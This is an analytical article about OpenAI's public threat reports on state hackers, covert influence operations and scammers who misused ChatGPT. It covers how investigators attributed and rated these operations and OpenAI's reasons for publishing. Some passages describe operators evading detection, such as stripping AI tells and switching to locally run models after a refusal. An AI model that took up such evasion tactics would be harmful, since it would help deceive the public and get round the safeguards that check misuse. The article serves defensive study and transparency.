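# OpenAI's "Disrupting malicious uses of AI" reports and its case for publishing them

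## What the reports are and how the series developed

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, closes accounts that break its usage rules, and since February 2024 it has published reports about some of them. Most of the reports carry some version of the title "Disrupting malicious uses of AI". They cover government hackers, propagandists who pose as ordinary citizens, people who sell surveillance tools, and scammers. OpenAI typically describes who it thinks held the accounts, what they asked the models to do and, where its investigators could find out, what happened afterwards elsewhere online.

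The reports use vocabulary from computer security. A threat actor is a person or group that uses a service to attack, deceive or defraud others. A covert influence operation is a deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. The disguise is the offense, even if many people sincerely hold the opinions being promoted. Threat intelligence is information about attackers that investigators gather and share to help others detect or stop them. An indicator is a concrete trace of an operation that another company can search for or block, such as the web domain of a fake news site. Attribution is the judgment of who is behind an operation, with a stated degree of confidence. For example, in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), OpenAI wrote that a set of accounts "very likely" originated in Russia, which is a much weaker claim than that the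 Russian state ran them.

### The joint disclosure of February 2024

The series began on February 14, 2024, with two posts about the same investigation. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), OpenAI announced that it had terminated the accounts of five groups with ties to governments: two Chinese, one Iranian, one North Korean and one Russian. Its partner Microsoft published a longer companion post, *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024).

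Microsoft's Threat Intelligence division was tracking more than 300 threat actors at the time, including 160 state groups, and followed the online identities and infrastructure they used. It collected activity from that infrastructure and passed it privately to OpenAI, which looked for the groups on its own platform and closed their accounts. The two posts may have helped other defenders, but they weren't needed to catch these five groups.

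The groups mostly asked the models for routine help. The Russian group, which Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard and others call Fancy Bear, has links to Russian military intelligence. It asked about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, possibly because of the war in Ukraine, and wanted help with basic scripts. The North Korean group, Emerald Sleet, looked for think tanks and experts on defense in the Asia-Pacific region. It also drafted text that could be used for phishing, which means sending messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files. Crimson Sandstorm, an Iranian group that Microsoft connects to the Revolutionary Guard, had the models write phishing emails. One posed as a message from an international development agency, and another was meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built. The group also asked how malware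 can evade detection.

Charcoal Typhoon, one of the two Chinese groups, researched companies and security tools, debugged code and produced content probably meant for phishing. Salmon Typhoon, the other, translated technical papers and looked up intelligence agencies and prominent people, which Microsoft compared to using a search engine. When Salmon Typhoon asked for code for an apparently malicious purpose, the model declined.

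OpenAI described each group in a single sentence and referred readers to Microsoft for more detail. Microsoft sorted the requests into categories such as "LLM-informed reconnaissance" (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT). It proposed adding the categories to ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques maintained by the nonprofit MITRE, so that security teams at different companies would have one set of names for the same behavior. OpenAI used the categories in its October 2024 report.

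OpenAI wrote that GPT-4, its leading model at the time, offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cybersecurity tasks beyond what attackers could already do with public tools that use no AI. This finding came from earlier tests that OpenAI had run with outside security experts rather than from the five cases, though OpenAI wrote that the groups' activity was consistent with it. Microsoft reported no significant attacks using the models it was monitoring.

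Both findings are narrow because they rest on five groups that Microsoft already knew well enough to follow, and at least one of them, Salmon Typhoon, still seemed to be trying out the technology. The findings are also dated. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Security* news page carried a post titled "Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities".

### From hackers to propagandists, and then to nearly everything

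The second publication, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 30, 2024), turned to influence operations. It described five that OpenAI had disrupted in the previous three months, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. Researchers already knew of the Russian Doppelganger, the Chinese Spamouflage and the Iranian International Union of Virtual Media. The other Russian operation was new, and OpenAI named it Bad Grammar. Its operators used the models to debug code for a Telegram bot and to write short political comments to post on Telegram. The Israeli case involved a company called STOIC, which Meta also banned, according to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*.

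This time OpenAI published a full-length report alongside the web post. It also began grading operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation has spread, from 1 (lowest) to 6 (highest). None of the five scored above 2, meaning that they were active on several platforms but had not spread into real communities.

In August 2024, less than three months before the American presidential election, OpenAI published a report on a single case, an Iranian operation called Storm-2035. Its investigators drew on a report that Microsoft had published the week before. *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) describes accounts that wrote articles for five websites, some posing as progressive news outlets and some as conservative ones, and short comments for a dozen accounts on X and one on Instagram. Most of the posts that OpenAI identified got few or no likes,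 shares or comments.

OpenAI first covered hacking and propaganda in the same report in October 2024. In *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), which announced the report, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since the start of the year. The report, *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), has eleven case studies, three of them about hacking groups. One of those groups, SweetSpecter, probably based in China, had been sending malicious emails to OpenAI employees. The other cases include a spam network, a set of accounts commenting on Rwanda's election, and a hoax about the use of AI.

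The running totals count the cases OpenAI chose to publish, so they are a poor guide to how common misuse is. Five groups in February, five operations in May and eleven case studies in October make 21, with Storm-2035 counted once. Elsewhere in the report OpenAI wrote that it had "published information about over 20 cases", so the headline number of operations disrupted appears to match the number made public. But OpenAI also called the October case studies a sample, which implies that there were others.

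From then until February 2026, a long report came out about every four months, and the range of abuses kept growing. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) marked the first anniversary on February 21, 2025, and claimed that OpenAI had been the first AI lab to publish reports on its disruptions. Their list of concerns now included scams, spam, child exploitation and authoritarian governments' use of AI to control their citizens. The February cases included fake job applicants and a surveillance operation with links to China. The Boston broadcaster GBH later recounted that the people behind the surveillance operation had used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales pitches for a social media monitoring tool. They claimed that the tool sent Chinese security services real-time reports about protests in the West.

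The next report, which OpenAI announced on June 5 in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), covered ten operations from three months of work. According to GBH, four probably originated in China. The others included Russian and Iranian influence operations, a spam campaign by a marketing company in the Philippines, a recruitment scam with links to Cambodia, and a deceptive employment scheme of a kind investigators associate with North Korea.

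By October 7, 2025, OpenAI had "disrupted and reported" more than 40 networks since February 2024, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's conclusion had hardly changed since its first post. Nimmo and colleagues wrote that threat actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster, but gain no new offensive capability from OpenAI's models.

On February 25, 2026, two years into the series, OpenAI published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), which draws attention to operators who use several companies' models at different points in their work. The full report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), lists eight case studies on scams and covert influence.

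Going by the earlier schedule, another long report was due in June 2026. OpenAI instead published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), a shorter release on one theme, covering two clusters of accounts that probably came from China. On August 25 it followed with a release on the Russian campaign, whose operators had promoted a supposed expert institute whose website was full of copied academic articles. OpenAI put that campaign at the lower end of category 3 on the Breakout Scale, a step above anything in the 2024 influence reports.

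A September 30 post, which OpenAI listed under security news, was about a "model-distillation campaign". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The post is a slightly odd fit with the others because the victim is OpenAI itself.

The latest release as of early December 2026, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 8), describes one Russian and one Iranian operation. The Russian operators ran a fake research center in Latin America and recruited local staff who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). One of the Russian campaigns drew a public response from a member of the European Parliament. That appeared to make it the widest-reaching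 influence operation OpenAI had come across, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

OpenAI has also republished old material as separate pages on its website, so counting cases there may produce duplicates. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024), for instance, is a case study from the October 2024 report.

### The investigators and the model they followed

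OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team, known inside the company as "I2", produces the reports. Its best-known member is Ben Nimmo, the principal investigator. Nimmo studied medieval languages and literature, then worked as a travel writer and journalist, and first came across Russian influence operations in the Baltic States in the early 2000s. Nimmo later co-founded the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, and became the first head of investigations at Graphika, a company that analyzes social media networks. Nimmo then spent three years at Meta as global lead for threat intelligence.

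In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), a conversation with the CNN anchor Jim Sciutto recorded in October 2025, Nimmo mentioned having been at OpenAI for a year and a half. That puts the move in the spring of 2024, after the joint post with Microsoft and before the first report on influence operations. Nimmo already knew some of the targets in that report. Nimmo had discovered Spamouflage in 2019, named it for its operators' use of spam as camouflage, and was at Meta when the company removed a large batch of the network's accounts.

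Albert Zhang, who focuses on threat actors in China, came from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. He, Matthew Richard and Nathaniel Hartley signed the February 2025 announcement with Nimmo. By October 2025, Richard was no longer listed and Kimo Bumanglag, Michael Flossman and Jack Stubbs had been added, bringing the total to six. The announcements of February, June and August 2026 list only "OpenAI" as the author, though Nimmo and Zhang presented the June findings.

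At that presentation, which OpenAI posted as *Event Replay* (2026), Nimmo described the team's job as catching what the other safety systems have missed. OpenAI can train a model to refuse plainly dangerous requests, but it can't sensibly train one to refuse every request for a tweet supporting a political candidate. An American might post such a tweet under their own name, which is fine, while someone with ties to Chinese law enforcement might post it from a fake American account, which is election interference. Their requests to the model would be almost identical. So the investigators look for patterns of deceptive behavior across accounts, and need to know what happens to the text after it leaves ChatGPT.

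Social media companies had faced the same problem for years. Facebook, Twitter and others began regularly removing networks of fake accounts and then publishing descriptions of what they had removed. OpenAI wrote in May 2024 that its own investigations were possible partly because platforms and independent researchers had published so much detailed threat reporting, and that it was now publishing its findings "as other tech companies do".

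OpenAI's reports don't copy Meta's exactly, because an AI company sees a different stage of an operation. OpenAI explained in October 2024 that threat actors mostly use ChatGPT after they have set up their email addresses and social media accounts but before they release anything. Its investigators can watch a fake persona being written, which Meta's can't, but they depend on what they can find on other companies' platforms to learn what audience that persona later reaches.

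The team's background may also have shaped which cases the reports cover. Hacking accounts for three of the eleven case studies in October 2024, and three of the four releases between June and October 2026 concern influence operations. Nimmo pointed out that OpenAI also employs specialists in child safety, terrorism and scams. Investigators who have spent their careers on propaganda will probably recognize it more readily than other abuse and find more to write about it.

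## What a report discloses and what it leaves out

Most of OpenAI's case studies start with who held the accounts, then explain how those people worked and what the models produced for them, and end with an assessment of impact. The first three parts make up the ABC framework, which describes an operation by actor, behavior and content.

François (2019) proposed the framework in *Actors, Behaviors, Content* as a guide for regulators and technology companies. François wrote that the American public was then mostly worried about who was behind fake accounts, while companies worried mostly about how the accounts behaved and governments about what the accounts posted. Anyone can read and judge a post, but platforms know far more than outsiders about actors and behavior. A company's report therefore adds the most information about actors and behavior, where readers also have to take the most on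 trust.

OpenAI used the framework unchanged in May 2024. That October, it replaced "content" with "completions", meaning model outputs, and explained only that this reflected "the role of AI in these analyses". Completions can differ from posted content, because an operator may edit the model's text or never post it. The October report describes an X account that picked fights using replies written by OpenAI's models. One of its posts contained an insult that the models had not written and that someone apparently added later.

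OpenAI moved away from the new term in mid-2026. In August, it used the headings "AI activity" and "Non-AI activity", which are probably clearer. Its October 2026 release has headings such as "Internal reporting" and "Planting articles", and keeps only "Actor" and "Impact" from the earlier headings.

### Bad Grammar: matching comments to outputs

The first case study in OpenAI's full May 2024 report, *AI and Covert Influence Operations*, is Bad Grammar, the Russian network on Telegram. Its operators got help with the code for their bot, then asked for short replies in Russian and English to specific Telegram posts. At least a dozen Telegram accounts published the results. The English replies were attributed to invented Americans on both sides of politics, who sometimes disagreed with each other under the same post.

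OpenAI could see the text its models had produced, and the investigators presumably knew where to look for it because the operators were replying to specific posts. They found accounts that repeatedly posted public comments matching the outputs. The repetition matters because two people might write the same short comment by chance, but are unlikely to keep doing so. The network also posted some of the model's refusal messages, which anyone on Telegram could have recognized as AI text.

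OpenAI published screenshots of the comments but not the outputs, so readers see only one side of the comparison.

Readers learn even less about the attribution. OpenAI wrote that it had linked the activity to "individuals from Russia" but did not explain how. The comments are consistent with a Russian operation, but plenty of people hold the views they expressed. They accused the presidents of Ukraine and Moldova of corruption, and after the terrorist attack in Moscow in March 2024, a new group of accounts called for unity between Tajiks and Russians. OpenAI did not offer the comments as evidence of origin or claim that the Russian state was involved.

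Bad Grammar scored 1 for impact because it stayed on Telegram and OpenAI found no sign that outsiders had spread its comments to any significant degree. Very few of the comments got a like or a reply, although the network apparently had a conversation with one user, who seems to have been a cryptocurrency scammer. The comments were usually a minority of the replies to a post, so they did not drown out other people.

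### SweetSpecter: from a phishing email to a table of requests

OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) begins with an attack on OpenAI employees rather than with activity on ChatGPT. In May 2024 a "credible source" told OpenAI that the source's security team had seen a hacking group sending phishing emails to employees' work and personal addresses. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help. Opening the attachment would have displayed a list of error messages while installing malware that could take screenshots, steal files and run commands. OpenAI contacted the employees it believed the group had targeted, and found that its existing controls had kept the emails out of their work inboxes.

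The investigators then examined the technical infrastructure behind the emails and found ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure. OpenAI banned the accounts and attributed them to SweetSpecter, a suspected Chinese group, based on an assessment from a credible source. OpenAI credited the security company Proofpoint for a picture of one of the emails, but did not say whether Proofpoint was that source.

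OpenAI sorted examples of the group's requests into the categories that Microsoft had proposed in February for MITRE's ATT&CK catalog. It did the same for the other two hacking groups in the October report, both suspected to be Iranian. CyberAv3ngers is known for attacking industrial equipment such as water systems, and STORM-0817 was building surveillance software for Android phones. The table below gives the number of examples in each category.

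| Category | What it covers | SweetSpecter | CyberAv3ngers | STORM-0817 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Research on targets and their technology | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Vulnerability research | Looking for weaknesses to exploit | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Scripting | Writing or fixing small programs | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Development | Building larger tools, including malware | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Social engineering | Tricking people into helping an attacker | 2 | 0 | 0 |
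| Detection evasion | Hiding code or activity from security tools | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Post-compromise activity | Steps after a break-in, such as collecting passwords | 0 | 4 | 0 |

OpenAI picked these examples, so the counts don't measure how often each group did a given thing. The individual entries are probably more useful to a defender than the categories. For example, earlier public reporting on CyberAv3ngers had concentrated on one type of industrial controller. OpenAI could see from the group's requests which other products it might try to attack, and companies that run those products can act on that information.

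The tables headed "Completions" list what the attackers asked, not what the models answered. An outside expert would need those answers to test OpenAI's conclusion that its models gave SweetSpecter no capabilities beyond what public sources offered. OpenAI has an obvious reason not to print them in a hacking case, but without them readers can't check the report's most reassuring finding.

### How OpenAI grades impact

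OpenAI grades influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which its own principal investigator, Nimmo, devised. In *The Breakout Scale*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, he argued that researchers rarely know what an operation is trying to achieve and so can't easily measure whether it worked. The scale instead measures how far the material travels, which they can observe.

| Category | What puts an operation there |
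|---|---|
| 1 | It spreads in one community on one platform |
| 2 | It spreads in one community on several platforms, or in several communities on one platform |
| 3 | It spreads in several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media amplify it |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

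The rating normally covers the whole operation, including parts that didn't involve AI. For example, the Russian campaign of August 2026, which promoted a supposed institute, got its Category 3 rating partly because of its Telegram channels. OpenAI says these generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. But the operators used ChatGPT mainly for promotional posts and channel logos. They did not use it to write the articles on the institute's website, and 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled were copied from other people's work.

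The highest rating OpenAI gave in its October 2024 report, the upper end of Category 3, went to a hoax. Someone had faked a ChatGPT error message, which no model had written, to make an X account look like a Russian troll.

OpenAI has not been entirely consistent about how much of an operation it rates. In May 2024, it rated only the part of Doppelganger's activity that involved OpenAI's models, and put that part in Category 2. Anyone comparing ratings across the series has to check what each one covers.

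Two influence operations in the February 2026 report reached the low end of Category 4 because news sites in Argentina and Africa had published some of their articles. OpenAI gave its first 5 that October, to Russia's "Dark Clark" operation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). This rise from 1 to 5 doesn't measure how persuasive AI text has become. OpenAI found in February 2026 that some posts from a single AI-generated batch got tens of thousands of views while others got almost none, probably mainly because some of the posting accounts were already more popular.

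According to *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, the scale also works for campaigns that try to go viral but has proved less useful for other kinds. An operation meant to reach a few officials by email could succeed completely without registering on the scale.

Scams have no equivalent scale, and the evidence on them is weaker. One February 2026 case was a fake dating service, run from Cambodia, that targeted men in Indonesia. In the actor section, OpenAI described it as "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month". In the impact section, it said its main evidence was what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT, and it could not verify their figures. A reader who stopped after the first paragraph would think the estimate was more reliable than it was.

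### What OpenAI publishes and what it shares privately

Every reader gets the narrative and the screenshots, with some details blacked out. These show what a type of operation looks like, but a security team can't load them into a filter.

Some case studies also include indicators. In May 2024 OpenAI published domains in tables arranged by the Online Operations Kill Chain, a Carnegie Endowment model that breaks an operation into stages, starting with acquiring assets. The model is meant to help defenders at different companies see which stage a trace belongs to and where they might interrupt the operation. The tables listed seven domains in total, from three of the five operations, all in the acquiring-assets stage. OpenAI said that the lists were not exhaustive and that it hoped outside researchers would build on them. It published no table for Bad Grammar and did not list that operation's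 Telegram accounts.

The table for the STORM-0817 case is much more detailed. OpenAI published a domain that the group was using to test its malware, six file paths from the server meant to control infected phones, and the names of the two Android packages that contained the malicious code. The malware was still in development, so other companies could in principle have started looking for it before the group put it to full use.

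OpenAI shares fuller information privately. In May 2024 it gave "detailed threat indicators" to industry peers and published only domain names. In later cases it said it had also shared information with the relevant authorities. Readers generally can't tell which companies received the material, what it contained or whether anyone used it. The public reports are therefore a poor basis for judging OpenAI's help to other defenders, since much of that help may never appear in them.

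### Names

When the security industry already has a name for a group, such as Spamouflage, Doppelganger or SweetSpecter, OpenAI normally uses it. This lets readers connect a new case to years of earlier research by others.

OpenAI gives operations that don't already have a name a nickname, which is often a joke. The name Zero Zeno, used for the Israeli operation, refers to the founder of Stoic philosophy and to the roughly zero people who engaged with the operation's posts. OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) describes a probable Chinese operation that posted about the South China Sea. The nickname combines the "nine-dash line", which marks China's claims there, with the punctuation mark that many people associate with ChatGPT. These names are easy to remember, but they don't connect an operation to anything outside OpenAI's reports until another company adopts them.

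OpenAI is more careful about naming companies. It identified STOIC as the firm behind Zero Zeno, but gave the operation a separate nickname because, it said, "technically we disrupted the activity, not the company". In June 2026, OpenAI wrote that the people posting about American data centers probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients, but it did not name the company or explain the omission. Perhaps the evidence was too thin to accuse a particular firm. Still, the name would have been one of the most useful facts in the report for journalists and for any platform where the company has accounts.

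### What readers cannot check

OpenAI rarely says how many accounts it banned in a case. It writes of "a cluster", "a small set" or "a small number", and tends to give an exact figure only when there was a single account, as with a Russian operation in Africa. In June 2025, Nimmo and colleagues wrote of accounts associated with "what appeared to be multiple suspected deceptive employment campaigns", without giving the number of accounts or campaigns. Without these numbers, people outside OpenAI can't tell whether an operation was run by one freelancer or a whole department, or whether a group that returns a year later has grown.

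OpenAI also mostly paraphrases prompts instead of quoting them in full. This is sensible for malware, but printing a request for a rude comment about a politician seems less dangerous, and researchers could learn a good deal from the exact wording.

OpenAI says more about where its leads come from than about how it detects misuse. One of the October 2024 influence cases began with an internal investigation and another with a report by Meta. All three hacking cases that month began with tips from sources OpenAI did not name. In October 2025, Nimmo and colleagues repeated that they look for patterns of behavior, which is too little detail for other AI companies to build a detector from but also gives attackers little help in avoiding one. The Chinese operators in the June 2026 report had written a detailed study of Facebook, partly to avoid having their accounts shut down, and would presumably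 study a guide to OpenAI's methods just as carefully.

OpenAI has less excuse for saying so little about how it selects cases. It wrote in October 2024 that it had chosen its cases "to illustrate the variety" of what it had disrupted. Choosing cases for variety will overrepresent unusual ones, and OpenAI did not say how many ordinary ones it had left out. The May 2024 report and the June and August 2026 releases contain no estimate of total misuse, no overall number of banned accounts and no figure for people banned by mistake. François had already suggested in 2019 that social media platforms should face questions about aggregate enforcement figures and appeals.

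The amount of detail has changed unevenly over the series, but OpenAI now often gives better reasons for its attributions. For SweetSpecter in 2024, readers had only an anonymous source's word that the accounts belonged to the group. A year later, OpenAI banned another set of accounts involved in phishing, also with apparent links to China. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) connects them to two groups that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had already described publicly. It adds that at least one email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Outsiders can look up both companies' research and judge the overlap themselves. In another case from the same month, OpenAI (2025) links accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the accounts' users had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such groups.

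OpenAI has also given reasons of this kind for attributions outside its hacking cases. In a February 2026 case, staff at a supposed Hong Kong consulting firm drafted emails inviting American officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. OpenAI attributed the operation to mainland China because the staff wrote in simplified characters, which are typical of the mainland, and mostly worked mainland business hours. For the Bad Grammar operation, OpenAI stated its attribution in one sentence and gave no reasons.

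Published indicators have become scarcer, at least in the shorter releases of 2026. Neither the June nor the August release has an indicator table, although the August one names a fake institute and some of its Telegram channels. The June release has only one impact section for its two campaigns. The newer case studies are easier for a journalist to follow and question, but the STORM-0817 table from 2024 is more useful to a security engineer looking for something to block.

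## Why OpenAI says it publishes, and what its cases show

OpenAI has added reasons for publishing over the course of the series. In the first post, in February 2024, it wrote that transparency makes everyone more aware and better prepared, "leading to stronger collective defense against ever-evolving adversaries". It also argued that the most sophisticated attackers give an early signal of practices that may later become common. OpenAI treated informing the public, which it promised to do "when warranted", as separate from regularly exchanging information with other companies.

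Later reports often use "sharing" to mean both telling particular parties privately and publishing. This makes the case for publishing look stronger than it is, because only some of OpenAI's reasons for sharing information are reasons to make it public.

In May 2024, OpenAI pointed to the precedent of other technology companies, whose reports had helped its investigators. That is a fair argument for reciprocating, but it assumes that publishing such reports works.

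OpenAI also argued in its October 2024 report that AI companies can notice connections between seemingly unrelated operations because of the stage at which they see them, but that this view can't replace other companies' defenses.

In February 2025, OpenAI called sharing a "force multiplier", arguing that its findings are more valuable when hosting companies, software developers, social media platforms and open-source researchers (who investigate using publicly available material) also have them. Of these groups, probably only the researchers would usually have to wait for a public report.

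In the same report, OpenAI gave a political reason for publishing, saying it wanted to protect "democratic AI" and stop authoritarian governments from using AI to control their citizens or coerce other countries. It hoped that publishing two Chinese cases would help the United States and its allies prepare. This reason does call for publication, because a private tip to Meta doesn't inform a public debate. But OpenAI has also used the phrase "democratic AI" in its policy proposals to the American government, so the reports support its lobbying as well as helping other people defend themselves.

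Nimmo's comments to the press suggest why OpenAI is keen to share its findings with social media companies. Michigan Public (2024) reported him saying that AI helps operators produce and translate more content, but that without a credible way to put it in front of people "you're going to struggle getting it across". If he is right, the companies that distribute an influence operation's posts are best placed to stop it.

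### Ban, private sharing or publication?

In the STORM-2035 case, Microsoft's public report on an Iranian operation's websites led OpenAI's investigators to the operators' ChatGPT accounts. Nobody had publicly connected the websites with the comments that the same people were writing for X and Instagram. After OpenAI told other companies, Meta confirmed that the operation's Instagram account, which posed as a supporter of Scottish independence, was linked to an Iranian network the company had already disrupted. OpenAI dates that disruption to 2021 in one passage and to December 2022 in another. The 2021 date is probably right, since the Meta report that OpenAI links to covers December 2021.

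Microsoft's publication therefore led to OpenAI's ban, while OpenAI's contribution to Meta's discovery seems to have been private. Neither ended the operation. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes a second ban, announced in June 2025, on accounts that were again writing batches of comments in English and Spanish. The X accounts that posted them posed as residents of the countries they targeted.

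The suspected North Korean case produced the clearest practical result. OpenAI banned a small cluster of accounts whose users were debugging code, and found that the code contained previously unknown addresses for downloading malicious files. It submitted the addresses to an online scanning service so that security companies could examine the files. According to OpenAI, several companies' products now reliably detect the files.

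Before publishing its report, OpenAI put a specific trace where the people who build security products would find it, rather than privately tipping off one company. Those products were already detecting the files when the report came out, so the report publicized the success but doesn't seem to have contributed to it.

In the Cambodian case, OpenAI banned accounts that were translating and writing messages for a romance scam on X, Facebook, Instagram and the messaging service LINE. The scammers often approached American men in their forties who worked in medicine, by replying to their posts about golf. OpenAI gave its findings to other companies, and Meta concluded that the activity appeared to come from a "newly stood up scam compound in Cambodia". The Meta post that OpenAI links to dates from November 2024, three months before OpenAI's report, so the credit goes to private sharing rather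 than publication. A lead from Meta also helped OpenAI ban another cluster of accounts that may have been involved in a Cambodian scam.

In the A2Z case, the ban itself seems to have caused most of the disruption. The operators, who were in the United States according to OpenAI, praised the government of Azerbaijan and commented on politics in several other countries. They used OpenAI's models to invent biographies for fake people, analyze other users' posts, and draft and proofread replies in many languages. OpenAI found about 150 accounts on X and Facebook that matched the activity, and wrote that an operation of this size would once have needed a large team.

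OpenAI banned the operators in early June 2024. The accounts it had identified then stopped posting throughout the election periods in the European Union, Britain and France. OpenAI had also informed other companies, but X and Facebook had evidently not removed all the accounts, because some started posting again in late August. The public report came out in October, too late to have caused the silence. OpenAI says the operators used its models at so many stages of their work that one ban disrupted several stages at once. Even so, some accounts were running again in less than three months, and the few new posts that looked AI-generated did not come from OpenAI's models.

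These four cases give little support to OpenAI's case for publishing its own reports, but there is more support for public reporting in general. Four of the eleven case studies in the October 2024 report began with something other people had published, such as Clemson University research on Rwanda's election, and another four began with OpenAI's internal investigations. If Microsoft, Meta and the Clemson researchers had kept their findings to themselves, OpenAI might have missed several operations on its own platform.

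There is also some evidence that OpenAI's reports have helped outsiders. In October 2024, OpenAI put a Russian operation called "Stop News" in Category 3 on the Breakout Scale, largely because a Welsh school, a Yorkshire church and other organizations seemed to have agreed to partner with the operation's fake news sites. VIGINUM, a French government agency that investigates foreign interference online, and open-source researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had apparently exploited flaws in the organizations' websites to add material without the administrators' knowledge. Nimmo and colleagues accepted the correction a year later and changed the rating. OpenAI would have been less likely to learn of its mistake if it had shared the case only with Meta and X.

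OpenAI's October 2026 release on the Iranian operation with seven invented journalists, which it called "Bogus Bylines", seems to have had a quicker effect. Antoniuk notes that OpenAI did not name the outlets that had published the articles, but journalists identified some of them. NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors in the Middle East Monitor. According to NPR, the Monitor has since taken down the author pages, but another persona's posts in the community section of Daily Kos were still online at the time of NPR's report.

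### Operators who return or switch models

The people OpenAI writes about can also read its reports, and may find them flattering. While the STORM-2035 accounts were still active, one user asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that Microsoft's exposure of the operation proved Iranian cyber operations had more impact than Russian or Chinese ones. OpenAI never found the article online.

A more serious worry is that operators will learn from the reports what gave them away. The Stop News operators offer the best test, because OpenAI caught them again in 2025. In its first report, OpenAI called their use of images "unusually prolific". The second time, they rarely asked for images, and VIGINUM observed that their use of AI-generated images had "fallen drastically" since Meta and OpenAI published their reports. The timing suggests they were reacting to the reports, though they might also have been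 reacting to the bans or to how few readers the images had attracted.

Exposure probably changed how the operators worked more than it hurt them. They turned to video, and Nimmo and colleagues report that they used ChatGPT to write scripts and sometimes prompts for other companies' video models. An AI-generated newsreader then praised Russia on TikTok and YouTube. The most popular TikTok video got 63,300 views, but OpenAI found no sign that people were sharing the videos or that the media were citing them. The operators also kept using the same fake news outlets, even though OpenAI had published four of the operation's domains a year earlier.

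Scammers have also adapted. One Cambodian network asked ChatGPT to remove long dashes, which many people take as a sign of AI writing. The scammers could have learned this without an OpenAI report, because people had been discussing it online for months.

People may find it easier to change models than to change their habits. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, who had criticized human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The plan included fake complaints from foreign residents and posts accusing her of far-right sympathies. The model refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to edit a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

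OpenAI concluded that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's notes described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on local computers. No AI company can ban someone from a model they run on their own computers. Still, the campaign seems to have achieved little. OpenAI found the campaign's hashtag in small quantities on several platforms, and most of the posts it identified on X got no reaction. The platforms did more visible damage to the campaign than OpenAI's refusal did. The user reported that they had taken down almost 200 of its accounts within days.

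OpenAI answers this objection by arguing that it should share more because operators return or switch models. Nimmo and colleagues wrote that large scam centers usually try to start again with some changes after a disruption, and that this is one reason to share information across the industry. In February 2026, OpenAI made a similar argument about operators who use several models.

This is a good argument for telling other AI companies, which are more likely to recognize a banned operator if they know what to look for. It is a weaker argument for telling the public, since OpenAI could contact those companies directly. But OpenAI can't always know in advance who will need the information. OpenAI eventually linked the people behind A2Z to an operation that Anthropic had disrupted, and said Anthropic's detailed public report had made the connection possible.

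Some people who need this information work outside the industry. The Chinese user's notes described a scheme to get a government critic, Hui Bo, restricted on X by provoking him into arguments and filing thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI found that X had restricted his account and that several accounts imitating his appeared in searches, but it couldn't confirm that the complaints were the cause. Hui Bo and other targets probably don't belong to the groups in which companies share indicators, so a published report may be their only way to find out what was done to them.

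### Does AI give attackers only efficiency?

OpenAI's most persistent message is that AI saves attackers time but doesn't give them a breakthrough. The subtitle of its May 2024 post on influence operations included the phrase "no significant audience increase due to our services". That October, OpenAI reported no "meaningful breakthroughs" in creating new malware or building viral audiences. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) contains a similar finding about Chinese posts on American data centers.

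The best evidence for Nimmo's point about distribution is the batch of AI-generated posts in the February 2026 report. OpenAI found six of the batch's seven tweets on different X accounts. The most successful got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least successful got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. But this is only one batch, and because the tweets were all AI-written, it doesn't show whether tweets written by people would have done better or worse.

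Operators can also buy distribution. In February 2025, OpenAI described a probable Chinese operator who used ChatGPT to turn Chinese articles into Spanish ones criticizing the United States. Mainstream news sites in Latin America published them, often on the same day. One site labeled an article as sponsored, and the operator had asked ChatGPT to translate references to receipts from a news organization, so at least some of the placements were probably paid for. The operator got past the obstacle Nimmo described with ChatGPT's translations and, probably, some money.

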